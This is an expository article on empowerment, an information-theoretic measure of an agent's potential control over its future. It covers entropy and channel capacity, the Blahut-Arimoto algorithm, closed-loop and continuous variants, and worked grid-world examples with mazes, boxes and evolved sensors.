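# Empowerment: measuring an agent's potential influence without naming a goal

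## What empowerment measures and why it leaves goals out

Empowerment is a quantity from information theory that measures, in bits, how much an agent could affect its own future. The agent can be an animal, a robot, a program in a simulated maze or a person using a machine. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) proposed it in *Empowerment* as a universal measure of control. Researchers have since rewarded artificial agents for seeking it, and some have suggested that AI assistants should protect the empowerment of the people they serve. Most measures of ability start from something the agent is trying to do, but the formula for empowerment contains no goal. The argument for leaving goals out is that they are difficult to include.

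### The trouble with averaging over goals

One way to measure how much an agent could achieve is to average how well it could do at many different goals, since often nobody can name a single one. A state is a complete description of the agent's situation in the model at one moment. An action is something the agent can do in a state, and a policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state. A reward function represents a goal by assigning a number to every state, with higher numbers for states that an agent with that goal wants more. For any one reward function, some policy collects the most reward from a given starting state. Averaging that highest total over many reward functions gives a measure of the agent's all-round ability. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) bases its measure, POWER, on such an average.

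Averaging over goals requires a goal prior, a probability distribution that weights the goals, and the result can depend entirely on that prior. Suppose that one position commits the agent to a single outcome, while another lets it choose between two others. If the reward of each outcome is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the committed agent can expect 1/2, and the agent with a choice can expect 2/3 because it takes the larger of two draws. If the prior instead puts all its weight on one goal, which gives a reward of 1 for the first outcome and 0 for everything else, the committed agent gets 1 and the other gets 0. Turner and colleagues point out the same reversal in their example, where a suitable prior gives the highest possible score to a dead end that the agent can never leave.

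One objection is that such a prior is rigged, and that someone who knows nothing about the agent's goals should treat all goals alike. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) argues that this kind of ignorance justifies only a few assumptions. Swapping the utilities of two outcomes should leave the probability of a goal unchanged, no range of utilities should have probability zero, and the agent should care about something. Ignorance doesn't justify assuming that utilities are evenly spread or that they are independent between outcomes. Many different priors satisfy Tarsney's conditions, and he proves that these conditions alone don't always determine how an agent's options rank by power.

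Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) made a more ambitious attempt at neutrality and had a similar problem. It scores an agent by a weighted sum of its performance over all environments that a computer could in principle simulate. Since the rewards come from the environment, the sum covers different goals as well. Environments with shorter programs get more weight, but the length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. *Universal Intelligence* acknowledges that the ranking of agents can change with the choice of this reference machine, though it adds that the order of some simple agents was not very sensitive to natural choices.

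Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much the ranking can depend on the choice of reference machine. For any computable policy, such as "do nothing", there is a reference machine whose prior puts heavy weight on an environment that gives zero reward forever after the first departure from that policy. Under such a prior, the policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. AIXI, a theoretical agent that by construction does best under its own prior, can score arbitrarily close to the minimum under another. Leike and Hutter regard these machines as unnatural, but report that attempts to define which machines are natural have so far failed.

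### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

Empowerment sets goals aside and counts the differences an agent could make. The count relies on three quantities from the theory of communication that Claude Shannon published in 1948. The first is entropy, the uncertainty about a variable X before anyone has observed it:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability of the value x, and the sum runs over all values. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin with two heads has an entropy of 0.

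Mutual information is the average number of bits that one variable tells about another:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

The last term is the uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows X. Suppose a person tosses a coin to decide whether a lamp should be on or off. An onlooker who sees the lamp learns 1 bit about the decision if the switch works and 0 bits if someone has cut the wire.

The figure depends on how the person uses the switch. Somebody who turns the lamp on only one time in ten conveys about 0.47 bits through exactly the same wiring. To describe the wiring alone, one takes the best case. A channel is the table of probabilities p(y | x) that gives each outcome for each input, and its capacity is the largest mutual information it allows when the input distribution is free:

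C = max over p(x) of I(X; Y)

The working switch has a capacity of 1 bit, which it reaches when "on" and "off" are equally likely. This input distribution is called the capacity-achieving distribution.

Mutual information is symmetric, so it doesn't show what causes what. A barometer reading helps predict the weather, but moving the needle doesn't change the weather. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013), a survey with the same short title as the 2005 paper, therefore requires the table to describe what happens to Y when somebody sets X, with common causes and reverse influence ruled out. Capacity in this sense has a direction, from the variable being set to the variable that changes.

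### The definition, and a count on a grid

Empowerment is the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to a later outcome variable, starting from a given state. The outcome variable is the later state or sensor reading in which the agent's influence counts. For a single step from state s, with A for the action and S′ for the outcome, the definition reads:

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

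For n steps the input becomes a whole sequence of actions, and S′ is the outcome after the last one:

Eₙ(s) = max over p(a₁, …, aₙ) of I(A₁, …, Aₙ; S′ | s)

The number n is the horizon. The 2005 definition uses open-loop sequences, which the agent fixes in advance. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) uses a closed-loop version, in which each action may respond to what has happened so far, and counts the whole path instead of only its endpoint. This version can never be lower than the 2005 one, because it maximizes over policies that include the fixed sequences, and the path includes the endpoint.

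Klyubin and colleagues used the agent's own sensor reading as the outcome variable, so an effect that the agent never perceives adds nothing to its empowerment. The later paper *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) described empowerment as the options "available and visible to the organism".

The mutual information, H(S′) − H(S′ | A), is high when outcomes are both varied and controllable, the two properties Kiefer (2025) describes in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*. If a floor throws its occupant to a random spot whatever the occupant does, the outcomes vary, but knowing the action removes none of the uncertainty, so the two terms cancel. The mutual information is also zero when an agent has many actions that all lead to the same outcome. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) describe an agent with a hundred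 actions and one perceived result, which has zero empowerment.

In a deterministic world, where every action has exactly one outcome, the formula becomes a matter of counting. Someone who knows the action knows the outcome, so H(S′ | A) is zero and only H(S′) remains. Entropy is largest when all possible values are equally likely, and the agent can always arrange this by spreading its choices suitably. If it can reach N distinguishable outcomes, the maximum is therefore

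E(s) = log₂ N

For example, suppose an agent on a grid of square cells can move north, south, east or west, or stay put, and the outcome variable is its position one step later. A move into a wall leaves it where it was. On open floor the five actions lead to five different cells, so empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. In a corner, two of the moves run into walls and have the same result as staying put, which leaves three outcomes and an empowerment of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Against a single wall there are four outcomes, so empowerment is 2 bits. At the end of a blind alley the agent can only stay or go back, so empowerment is 1 bit. In a sealed cell every action has the same outcome, and empowerment is zero.

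The corner also shows why empowerment is defined as a maximum over action probabilities. If the agent there picked its five actions with equal probability, it would stay put three times in five, and the mutual information would be only 1.37 bits. To reach 1.58 bits, it has to give the three actions that leave it in place a combined probability of one third. Duplicate actions therefore neither raise nor lower empowerment. With a horizon of two steps, an agent on open floor has 25 action sequences but can end up in only 13 cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 13, or 3.70 bits.

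### Potential, as distinct from behaviour

On open floor, the capacity-achieving distribution gives each of the five actions a probability of one fifth. An agent that followed it would wander aimlessly, which nobody expects of a real agent. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call the distribution "a device for scoring the state" and stress that it does not model what the person in that state will do.

An agent that seeks empowerment computes its empowerment in each state it could reach and heads for the state with the highest value. From the corner it walks towards open floor, where it may then stay by repeating the same action at every step. Its actual actions then convey 0 bits, while its empowerment is still 2.32 bits. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with a hiker who stays on a peak and could take any of many trails down, but makes use of that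 freedom by setting off along one. The paper uses "potential empowerment" for the capacity and "effective empowerment" for the mutual information that a particular set of policies achieves. The 2005 definition is of potential empowerment, which is usually what "empowerment" means without an adjective.

Empowerment leaves out goals because it assumes that the agent could adopt any probability distribution over its actions. *Active Inference* (2026), a paper on measuring agency in AI systems, calls this the "free choice assumption". An agent with preferences will favour some actions over others, so its choices will usually carry less information than the channel allows. The assumption disregards those preferences, so two people in the same state with the same abilities have the same empowerment, even if one wants to reach the corner and the other wants to get out of it.

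Empowerment does require a model of the world, because the calculation uses the table of probabilities. *Active Inference* distinguishes the control that the agent could have in principle, which is the capacity calculated with the true probabilities, from the control that the agent thinks it has, which is the capacity calculated with its own beliefs. A prisoner who does not know that the door is unlocked scores differently on the two.

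### Why the proposers wanted a measure without a task

Klyubin and colleagues began by objecting that people who build adaptive systems usually have to design and adjust a new utility function for each case, to tell the system which situations to prefer. Living things seem to manage without this. Natural selection gives feedback mainly through death, which does little to help an individual decide what to do now, and with the small populations available, that feedback seems too sparse to shape behaviour for every situation. Homeostasis, the regulation of variables such as body temperature, gives each organism more immediate guidance. The principle is general, but the variables are specific to each species.

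Klyubin and colleagues therefore look for something that more specific measures of success have in common. Their examples are the concentration of sugar around a bacterium, the rank of a chimpanzee in its group and the money in a person's bank account. With more sugar, the bacterium survives longer and so could reach more places. A higher-ranking chimpanzee has a wider choice of mates, and a person with more money can take part in more activities of nearly every kind. In the board game Othello, strategy improved when players discovered that "mobility", the number of moves open to them in a given position, was worth seeking for its own sake. Klyubin and colleagues summarize the idea as a rule of thumb, "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

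Salge and colleagues add an everyday example. Most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even if they have no bottle to open and have never compared their possible lives with and without one. These people appear to rely on a general sense of being prepared, which empowerment is meant to measure.

The survey describes empowerment as local, universal and task-independent. It is local because the agent needs to know only how its own surroundings respond to it. It is universal because it applies to any agent whose interaction with the world can be described in probabilities, so its values remain comparable even after the agent's body has changed completely. It is task-independent because calculating it requires no goal or external reward. Salge and colleagues qualify this last claim, writing that the formalism should keep the same structure in most situations "apart from minor niche-dependent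 parameters". Somebody still has to set those parameters, and whether they are minor is open to dispute.

Salge and colleagues also sort the ambitions of the field into three hypotheses:

- The behavioural hypothesis holds that evolution has produced organisms which, when they have no specific goal, behave as if they were maximising their empowerment. In its weak form, the only one the survey puts forward for living things, the organism need not compute anything; some cheaper instinct may point the same way.
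- According to the evolutionary hypothesis, adaptation tends to increase an organism's empowerment. Sensors that register nothing the organism can affect, and actions whose effects it cannot sense, should disappear over the generations.
- The AI hypothesis says that empowerment can give an artificial agent a motivation which needs no task and still helps with a range of tasks.

The survey does not treat any of them as established, and it warns that they may not be testable by experiment in this general form. The 2005 paper offers a thought experiment that works both for and against the evolutionary hypothesis. If sensing takes resources, selection for empowerment will remove the eyes of an animal that lives in total darkness, as expected. But if the animal can produce a flash that its eyes can see, the same selection will preserve both the flash and the eyes, because empowerment counts influence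 in full even when it serves no purpose.

Salge and colleagues concede that the AI hypothesis has a limit, because an agent that maximises empowerment will not go to a low-empowerment state even if somebody wants it to. This makes empowerment the wrong motivation for a robot that is meant to park in the corner. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that channel capacity has no clear interpretation as an ability to attain goals, which they consider a key part of what people mean by power. Ji and colleagues do prove a link between empowerment and later success for worlds with finitely many states, but the link depends on a prior that favours no direction among rewards. Under a prior that does favour some directions, an empowered state may not help at all, so judging whether empowerment is useful still requires an assumption about goals.

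### The question of a hidden choice

Tarsney's discussion of power illustrates the difficulty with an agent that can go up or down. Going up gives it a fixed lottery over three outcomes, with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down lets it choose between two lotteries over the same outcomes, with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 or 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. After going up, the agent has nothing left to decide, so its empowerment is zero. After going down, it has a choice with a capacity of about 0.03 bits, so empowerment ranks "down" slightly above "up".

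An agent that prefers the first outcome to the second does better by going up, and an agent with the opposite preference does better by going down. Any prior over goals that treats the outcomes alike makes these two preferences equally likely, so it doesn't support ranking either action above the other. Empowerment still ranks them, without using any goal.

That judgment can come only from four decisions made by whoever builds the model: the outcome variable, the resolution at which outcomes count as different, the horizon, and the rule that the agent's choices should be as informative as possible. Is any of these decisions equivalent to choosing a distribution over goals, or does empowerment make that choice unnecessary?

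## How empowerment is calculated when outcomes are noisy

When every action has exactly one outcome, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of reachable outcomes. Counting outcomes no longer works when chance affects them. Suppose the lamp switch is faulty, and one time in ten, at random, the lamp does the opposite of what the switch position calls for. Either position can now leave the lamp on or off, so the count still gives 1 bit. It would also give 1 bit if the switch had no effect and the lamp came on at random half the time. Noise can also raise the count while removing control. If the floor that throws its occupant to a random spot has 25 cells, the count gives 4.64 bits, although empowerment is zero.

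The full formula, H(S′) − H(S′ | A), handles noise by subtracting the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the action. With the faulty switch, this remainder is the same for both positions:

h(0.1) = −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 = 0.469 bits

The first term, H(S′), is at most 1 bit, and it reaches that value when the agent chooses the two positions equally often. The empowerment is therefore

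E = 1 − h(0.1) = 0.531 bits

Information theorists call this table of probabilities the binary symmetric channel. An error rate of 10% reduces the capacity by nearly half because nobody can tell which outcomes are errors. If the lamp flashed red instead of showing the wrong state, the capacity would be 0.9 bits. The capacity is zero at an error rate of 50% and a full bit again at 100%, since a switch that always does the opposite is as useful as one that works.

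### The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm

With the faulty switch, symmetry shows which action probabilities are best. In most cases someone has to search for them, and the standard method is an algorithm that Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published independently in 1972. It works on the table p(s′ | s, a) for a single state s:

1. Give each action a starting probability p₀(a), usually the same for all. None may be zero, because the algorithm only multiplies probabilities and so can never revive an action that starts at zero.
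2. Work out how often each outcome would occur under the current probabilities: qₖ(s′) = Σ pₖ(a) p(s′ | s, a), summed over the actions.
3. For each action, measure how far its outcomes stand out from that average: dₖ(a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) log₂ [p(s′ | s, a) / qₖ(s′)], summed over the outcomes.
4. Move probability towards the actions that stand out: pₖ₊₁(a) = pₖ(a) · 2^dₖ(a) / zₖ, where zₖ is whatever number makes the new probabilities add up to 1.
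5. Return to step 2, and stop when the estimate Eₖ = Σ pₖ(a) dₖ(a) hardly changes from one round to the next.

As an example, take a door with a lever that sticks half the time. An agent that leaves the lever alone always finds the door shut, and an agent that pulls it finds the door open or shut with equal probability. If the agent starts by choosing evenly, the door opens a quarter of the time. Leaving the lever alone then has d = log₂ (1/0.75) = 0.415, and pulling it has d = ½ log₂ (0.5/0.75) + ½ log₂ (0.5/0.25) = 0.208. The algorithm continues as follows:

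| Round | Probability of pulling | d, leave alone | d, pull | Estimate (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.415 | 0.208 | 0.311 |
| 1 | 0.464 | 0.381 | 0.244 | 0.317 |
| 2 | 0.441 | 0.359 | 0.271 | 0.320 |
| Limit | 0.400 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 |

At the optimum, the agent pulls the lever 40% of the time and the two values of d are equal. If one action had a larger d than the other, choosing it more often would raise the mutual information. The capacity always lies between the current estimate and the largest d, so the starting round shows that it is between 0.311 and 0.415 bits. Further rounds can make this range as narrow as needed.

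The problem is concave, so every local maximum is also the overall maximum, and the search can't get stuck at a lower one. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) adds that empowerment can be calculated separately for each state. The calculation needs only that state's table, whereas the usual methods for computing long-run reward pass values between neighbouring states.

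In the lever example, optimising the probabilities adds only 0.011 bits, but over longer horizons it can matter much more. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, worked through a noisy world with three states and two actions. Once the agent enters one of these states, it can never leave. Over five steps there are 32 action sequences, and many of them end there. If the agent starts in the state where its two actions have different outcomes, choosing all 32 sequences equally often gives about 0.19 bits. The optimal probabilities give 1 bit, the same as for a single step, because they favour the few sequences that still lead to different states.

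### Setting an action and watching one

A record of what an agent did and what happened next may not supply the right table. Suppose a commuter takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is bad, and it rains on nine in ten umbrella days and one in ten other days. These frequencies match those of the faulty switch, so the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm would return 0.531 bits, as if the commuter influenced the weather. If the commuter tossed a coin each morning to decide whether to take the umbrella, it would rain equally often with and without it, and the capacity would be zero.

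Recorded data can also fail to reveal influence. A thermostat runs the boiler hard on cold nights and gently on mild ones, so the room stays at 20 degrees. The log shows no relation between the boiler's output and the room's temperature, although anyone who set the boiler by hand could make the room hot or cold.

Salge and colleagues avoid both errors by requiring a table that describes what happens when somebody sets the action. They call it interventional, following Judea Pearl's theory of causation. Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, describe the ordinary calculation as disconnecting the agent's sensors from its actions and then choosing the actions freely. This is easy in a simulated world, where the programmer wrote the table. For an animal or a person, somebody has to run an experiment or defend a causal model, and a record of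 ordinary behaviour has no entries for actions the agent never takes.

### When the agent does not know its own state

The effect of an action usually depends on the state, which the agent may not know. Consider a staircase lamp with a switch at each end, where "up" turns the lamp on or off depending on the position of the other switch. A person who can see the other switch has an empowerment of 1 bit, whatever its position. If the person doesn't know the position and both are equally likely, we average the outcome probabilities for the two positions. "Up" and "down" then each leave the lamp on half the time, so the channel capacity is zero. If the person has a hint about the position that is right nine times in ten, the capacity is 0.531 bits, the same as for a faulty switch that does the opposite of what it should one time in ten.

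Salge and colleagues call these quantities average state-dependent, context-free and contextual empowerment, where the context K is whatever the agent's memory and sensors reveal about the state R. They always stand in the same order:

E(free) ≤ E(K) ≤ E(R)

The proof has two steps. First, for any fixed action probabilities, the mutual information of the averaged table is at most the average of the separate tables' mutual informations. Second, an agent that knows which table applies can choose the best probabilities for each one, which raises that average or leaves it unchanged. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) describes the context-free value as a measure of general ability only, because averaging hides how an action's effect varies between states.

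The wiring of the staircase is the same in all three cases. Without knowing the other switch's position, a person can change the lamp but can't choose whether it ends up on. Salge and colleagues also define an optimal context, the least information about the state that is enough to reach E(R). In this example, the optimal context is the position of the other switch and leaves out irrelevant details such as the colour of the carpet.

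*Active Inference* contains a worked example in a small T-shaped maze. One arm, chosen at random, holds cheese and the other gives a shock, and a cue shows which is which. The agent can go left, go right or visit the cue. Once it enters an arm, it observes the same thing forever. At the start, left and right each lead to cheese or shock with equal probability, so they count as one action. With the cue as the second action, empowerment is 1 bit. After the agent visits the cue, the three actions have three different predictable outcomes, and empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. Inside an arm it is zero. An agent that already knew where the cheese was would have 1.585 bits at the start, 0.585 more than one that didn't.

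The agent in this example is uncertain about its state but right about how the maze works. The inequality above does not cover mistaken beliefs, because uncertainty about the state can only lower the average figure, while a false belief can raise or lower it. *Active Inference* calls the capacity of the true table objective empowerment and the capacity of the believed table subjective empowerment. The prisoner from the earlier example, who does not know that the door is unlocked, has more objective than subjective empowerment. An agent that wrongly believes that a dead switch works has a subjective empowerment of 1 bit and an objective empowerment of zero.

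### Actions that respond to events

The 2005 definition uses open-loop action sequences, which keep the calculation simple because each sequence can have its own row in the table, like a single long action. Tiomkin and colleagues compare an agent that follows such a sequence to a blindfolded robot on a windy bridge. The robot would fall off on many of its planned routes, but without the blindfold it could correct its course after each gust.

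Allowing such corrections complicates the measurement, because influence now runs in both directions. Suppose a lamp flashes red or green at random and an agent presses the button of the colour it has just seen. Over ten flashes, actions and observations share 9 bits of mutual information, yet the agent affects nothing. James Massey's directed information, from 1990, counts only what flows from actions A to observations O:

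I(A₁, …, Aₙ → O₁, …, Oₙ) = Σ I(A₁, …, Aᵢ; Oᵢ | O₁, …, Oᵢ₋₁), summed over i from 1 to n

Each term is the information that the actions so far carry about the newest observation, beyond what the earlier observations already provide. For the agent with the buttons, every term is zero. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) uses a conservation law which states that the total mutual information is the sum of the flow from actions to observations and the flow from observations to actions. The button-presser's 9 bits are all in the second flow, which Abel and colleagues call plasticity, meaning how much observations shape the agent.

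Philippe Capdepuy defined closed-loop empowerment as the largest directed information that any policy can achieve. Abel and colleagues consider this the appropriate definition because it is more general. Its values aren't directly comparable with those of the 2005 definition, because directed information is summed over every observation along the way, while the 2005 definition covers only the last observation.

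The process empowerment of Tiomkin, Salge and Polani keeps the focus on the last outcome. With S₁ to Sₙ₋₁ for the states on the way, it is

E(s) = max over policies of I(A₁, …, Aₙ, S₁, …, Sₙ₋₁; Sₙ | s)

Tiomkin and colleagues compute process empowerment with an extended Blahut-Arimoto algorithm that updates a separate policy for each time step. They tested it on a grid where a bridge three cells long leads to a wide open area. Water lies on either side of the bridge, where the agent can no longer do anything, and the wind sometimes pushes the agent to a random neighbouring cell. Without wind, open-loop and process empowerment are equal. As the wind grows stronger, both fall and the gap between them widens. Process empowerment rises all the way across the bridge, but open-loop empowerment dips in the middle, so an agent that always moves towards higher open-loop empowerment stays on the near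 side.

In a second simulation, a fixed rule pushed the agent to the right, into a horseshoe-shaped obstacle. The agent got around it when some empowerment-seeking steps were mixed in. When 20% of the moves were random, process empowerment still got the agent around the obstacle, but open-loop empowerment no longer did.

Salge and colleagues had expected feedback to make little difference in most scenarios. These results show that open-loop values can mislead where the path is narrow and a single slip can't be undone. They don't settle whether feedback matters in most scenarios, because Tiomkin and colleagues designed the tests to bring out the difference.

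Process empowerment has its own flaw, as Tiomkin and colleagues acknowledge. It counts what the intermediate states reveal about the last one, even when the agent had no part in it. Suppose a coin that the agent can't touch lands at random in the first step and lies still in the second. The first state predicts the second perfectly, so the formula gives this powerless agent 1 bit of process empowerment, while Capdepuy's version correctly gives zero. Tiomkin and colleagues consider a stricter measure that leaves out the intermediate states, but they don't have an equally convenient algorithm for it.

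### The cost of looking further ahead

For both versions, the computation needed for an exact answer grows exponentially with the horizon. With five actions there are 5ⁿ sequences of n steps, or 3,125 sequences for five steps and nearly 9.8 million for ten. In the sampling method of Jung and colleagues, the computation in each round grows with the square of the number of sequences, because the method compares sampled outcomes of every sequence with the predictions for every other. Their experiments typically use horizons of three or five steps. Process empowerment takes even more computation, since a policy needs an entry for every possible history of actions and observations. For larger systems, researchers usually train a neural network to estimate a lower limit on empowerment, known as a variational bound.

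### Continuous outcomes and the need for noise

When outcomes vary continuously, as positions, angles and speeds do, the exact capacity can be infinite. If an agent could set a position to any real number and read it back without error, the digits of that number could carry a message of unlimited length. A computer's limited precision doesn't solve the problem, because in a simulation without noise almost every action sequence ends at a slightly different number. Empowerment is then close to the logarithm of the number of sequences in nearly every state, a result Salge and colleagues call meaningless.

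A finite and useful empowerment value requires a limit on how finely outcomes can be distinguished. Jung and colleagues add a little random noise to deterministic simulations and interpret it as the limited precision of sensors or motors. Sorting outcomes into bins also works, though the bin edges can create differences between states that don't exist in the system.

If the noise is Gaussian, meaning that it follows a bell curve, an approximation makes the calculation fast. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, describe it in four steps. They first let the system run without any action and work out how a small push at each moment would shift the final state. This gives a linear rule,

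S′ = F A + Z

where the matrix F holds the responses to the pushes. They then assume that the actions also follow a Gaussian distribution, and add the observation noise Z. The last step finds the best distribution under a cap P on the power of the actions, their average squared size. Without the cap, the agent could drown out any noise by pushing harder.

Linear algebra splits F into independent directions, each with a gain σᵢ that gives the strength of the agent's effect in that direction. If the noise has the same variance N in every direction, empowerment is

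E = max Σ ½ log₂ (1 + σᵢ² Pᵢ / N), where the powers Pᵢ add up to at most P

Salge and colleagues print the gain without the square, but the square follows from their own equations. The noise is necessary because E grows without limit as N approaches zero.

A rule called water-filling gives the best division of the power. Each direction is like a section of a tank whose floor stands at height N/σᵢ², so the floor is lowest where the agent has the most effect. Pouring in the total power P fills the lowest sections first, and the depth of water over each section is its share Pᵢ. Suppose N is 1 and the squared gains are 4 and 1, which puts the floors at 0.25 and 1. If the total power is 0.5, it all goes to the stronger direction, and empowerment is 0.79 bits. If the total power is 2, the water rises to 1.625, the directions get 1.375 and 0.625, and empowerment is 1.70 bits.

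Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, used this approximation to control a simulated pendulum with a weak motor and no reward. The pendulum started out hanging down, and at each moment the controller chose the action that most increased empowerment half a second ahead. The controller swung the pendulum back and forth for about 13 seconds until it stood upright, then held it there with very small forces. The computed empowerment values converged as the time steps became shorter. In their paper on process empowerment, Tiomkin and colleagues note that the method's computation time grows only in proportion to the number of time steps. That speed depends on the assumption that the actions are weak enough for their effects to be roughly linear.

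### Where the channel comes from

For a finite table of probabilities, the capacity has exactly one value, which the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm can approximate to any desired precision. Two people can easily start from different tables for the same maze, though, and so may calculate different capacities.

In an example from *Active Inference*, a standard software version of the T-shaped maze has 24 possible observations, which combine the agent's position, the reward and the cue. Every action in this version leads to a different set of observations, so empowerment starts at its maximum, and visiting the cue can't raise it. The rise from 1 bit to 1.585 bits appears only in the simplified, purpose-built maze with four observations. *Active Inference* suggests measuring empowerment only over the observations that the agent has preferences about. This would solve the problem by using the agent's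 goals to choose the outcome variable.

The noise can also depend on assumptions. Shah and colleagues study groups of agents and treat the other agents' actions as noise for each agent, so an agent's empowerment depends on how the others are assumed to act. In *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) propose measuring empowerment per unit of energy and ask anyone reporting this figure to state the horizon and the resolution or noise model. They describe the resulting numbers as "benchmark-relative rather than universal". The algorithm takes the table of outcome probabilities as its input and cannot show whether that table is the right one.

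## Grid-world calculations: how sensors, horizon and resolution set the result

In a small world without noise, anyone can check an empowerment value by counting outcomes. There is no estimation error, so two calculations for the same spot differ only if they use different tables of outcomes. Much of the early research on empowerment consists of such calculations. Empowerment is often highest in places that people would also favour, but the sensor, the horizon and the resolution can change which places score highest.

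### The maze

Klyubin and colleagues calculated empowerment for every cell of a 10-by-10 maze. Walls block many moves, and the agent's sensor reads its position. Since the agent can also stay put, its n-step empowerment is the logarithm of the number of cells within n moves. With a horizon of five steps, empowerment ranges from 3.46 bits (11 reachable cells) in the worst-placed cell to 5.52 bits (46 cells) in the best-placed one. On an endless floor without walls, the agent could reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps, which gives 61 cells, or 5.93 bits, for five steps.

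Klyubin and colleagues also found that cells with higher 10-step empowerment tended to be closer to the rest of the maze, as measured by the average length of the shortest path to every other cell. This link would be useful because calculating the average distance requires a map of the whole maze, while calculating empowerment requires only a map of the surroundings. Here, however, the surroundings can include most of the maze. The highest 10-step value is 6.41 bits, which means that the agent can reach 85 of the 100 cells.

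Arithmetic accounts for much of the link. Let g be the number of cells in the maze and Nₙ the number within n steps of the agent, including its own. A cell at distance d is out of reach at the horizons 0, 1, …, d − 1, so it is missing from the count exactly d times. Adding up the missing cells over all horizons therefore gives the total distance to all cells:

total distance = Σ (g − Nₙ), summed over n = 0, 1, 2, …

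Empowerment at horizon n is log₂ Nₙ, so it determines one term of this sum. It tracks the whole sum closely if cells that can reach many others at one horizon can also do so at the other horizons. This fails for a large hall whose only exit is a long corridor, because an agent in the hall can reach many cells within five steps but is far from the cells beyond the corridor.

The average distance is also the expected length of the agent's trip to a target cell when every cell is equally likely to be the target. In this maze, then, empowerment roughly agrees with a score that uses a uniform prior over goal cells. Klyubin and colleagues note that this agreement would end if the task were to avoid a predator, because predators don't affect the average distance. Empowerment can account for the predator if all actions of a dead agent have the same effect in the model, which makes the dead agent's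 empowerment zero.

In *On Preferred States of Agents* (2008), Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv tested the link between empowerment and closeness centrality, the inverse of a state's total distance to all other states, on larger examples. One was a grid with a box that the agent could push, which had 419,121 states. The other was a random network of 400,000 nodes, a few of which had very many connections. Empowerment correlated strongly with centrality in both, provided the horizon suited the world. On the grid, empowerment was the same everywhere until the box came within the agent's horizon, so it missed differences in centrality further out. In the network, long horizons made almost every node reachable from almost every other, so the best-connected nodes no longer stood out.

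Anthony and colleagues suggest starting with the shortest horizon and lengthening it until differences appear. They describe the comparison with centrality as a "sanity check", and expect that a version of centrality limited to nearby nodes would have shown a similar correlation. Salge and colleagues add that nobody has worked out in which worlds empowerment reflects such global properties. It can't reflect them in every world, because something just beyond the horizon may be completely different.

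### One box, three kinds of map

In a second experiment, Klyubin and colleagues placed a single box on an endless grid and varied two things: whether the agent could push the box, and whether its sensor read the box's position as well as its own. With a horizon of five steps, they obtained these values:

| | Sensor reads only the agent's position | Sensor also reads the box's position |
|---|---|---|
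| Agent can't push the box | 5.86 to 5.93 bits, lower near the box | 5.86 to 5.93 bits, lower near the box |
| Agent can push the box | 5.93 bits everywhere | 5.93 to 7.79 bits, higher near the box |

Suppose the agent stands directly west of the box and has two time steps. On open floor, it could reach 13 cells. A box that doesn't move blocks its own cell and the one behind it, which leaves 11 cells, or 3.46 bits. If the agent can push the box and see it, three of the 13 cells count twice, because the agent can end up there with the box in either of two positions. For example, it can end up where it started by waiting, which leaves the box in place, or by stepping east and back, which shifts the box by one cell. That makes 16 outcomes, or exactly 4 bits. If the agent can push the box but not see it, each of these pairs counts as one outcome, and the total is 13.

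Sensing the box affects the empowerment map only if the box can move, because a fixed box always gives the same reading. If the box can move, the sensor determines whether the map is flat or has a peak. The agent's actions affect the world in the same way with or without the sensor. As Salge and colleagues point out, the sensor only lets the agent distinguish states that already existed.

Even in the same room, the position that gives an agent the most empowerment also depends on its strength and sensors. To maximize empowerment, an agent too weak to push a heavy box should keep away from it, while an agent that can both push and see the box should stand next to it. An agent that can push the box but can't see it has no reason to prefer one spot to another.

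### Sensors chosen for their empowerment

Instead of choosing a sensor by hand, one can pick the sensor that gives the most empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues tried this with an evolutionary search. The agent moved on a grid with a signal source at the centre, and its sensor had up to 20 sampling points placed around its body. The sensor's reading was the index of the point with the strongest signal. The search kept the layouts with the highest 4-step empowerment, after subtracting a small penalty for each sampling point.

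For agents near the source, the best layouts were clusters of points that measured roughly where the source was. In a later version of the experiment, the agent was moved away one cell at a time, and at a distance of about 12 cells the best layouts changed suddenly from clusters to arcs that measured only the direction of the source. Nobody had programmed either type of sensor, and the result supports the idea that empowerment can help to fit a sensor to its surroundings.

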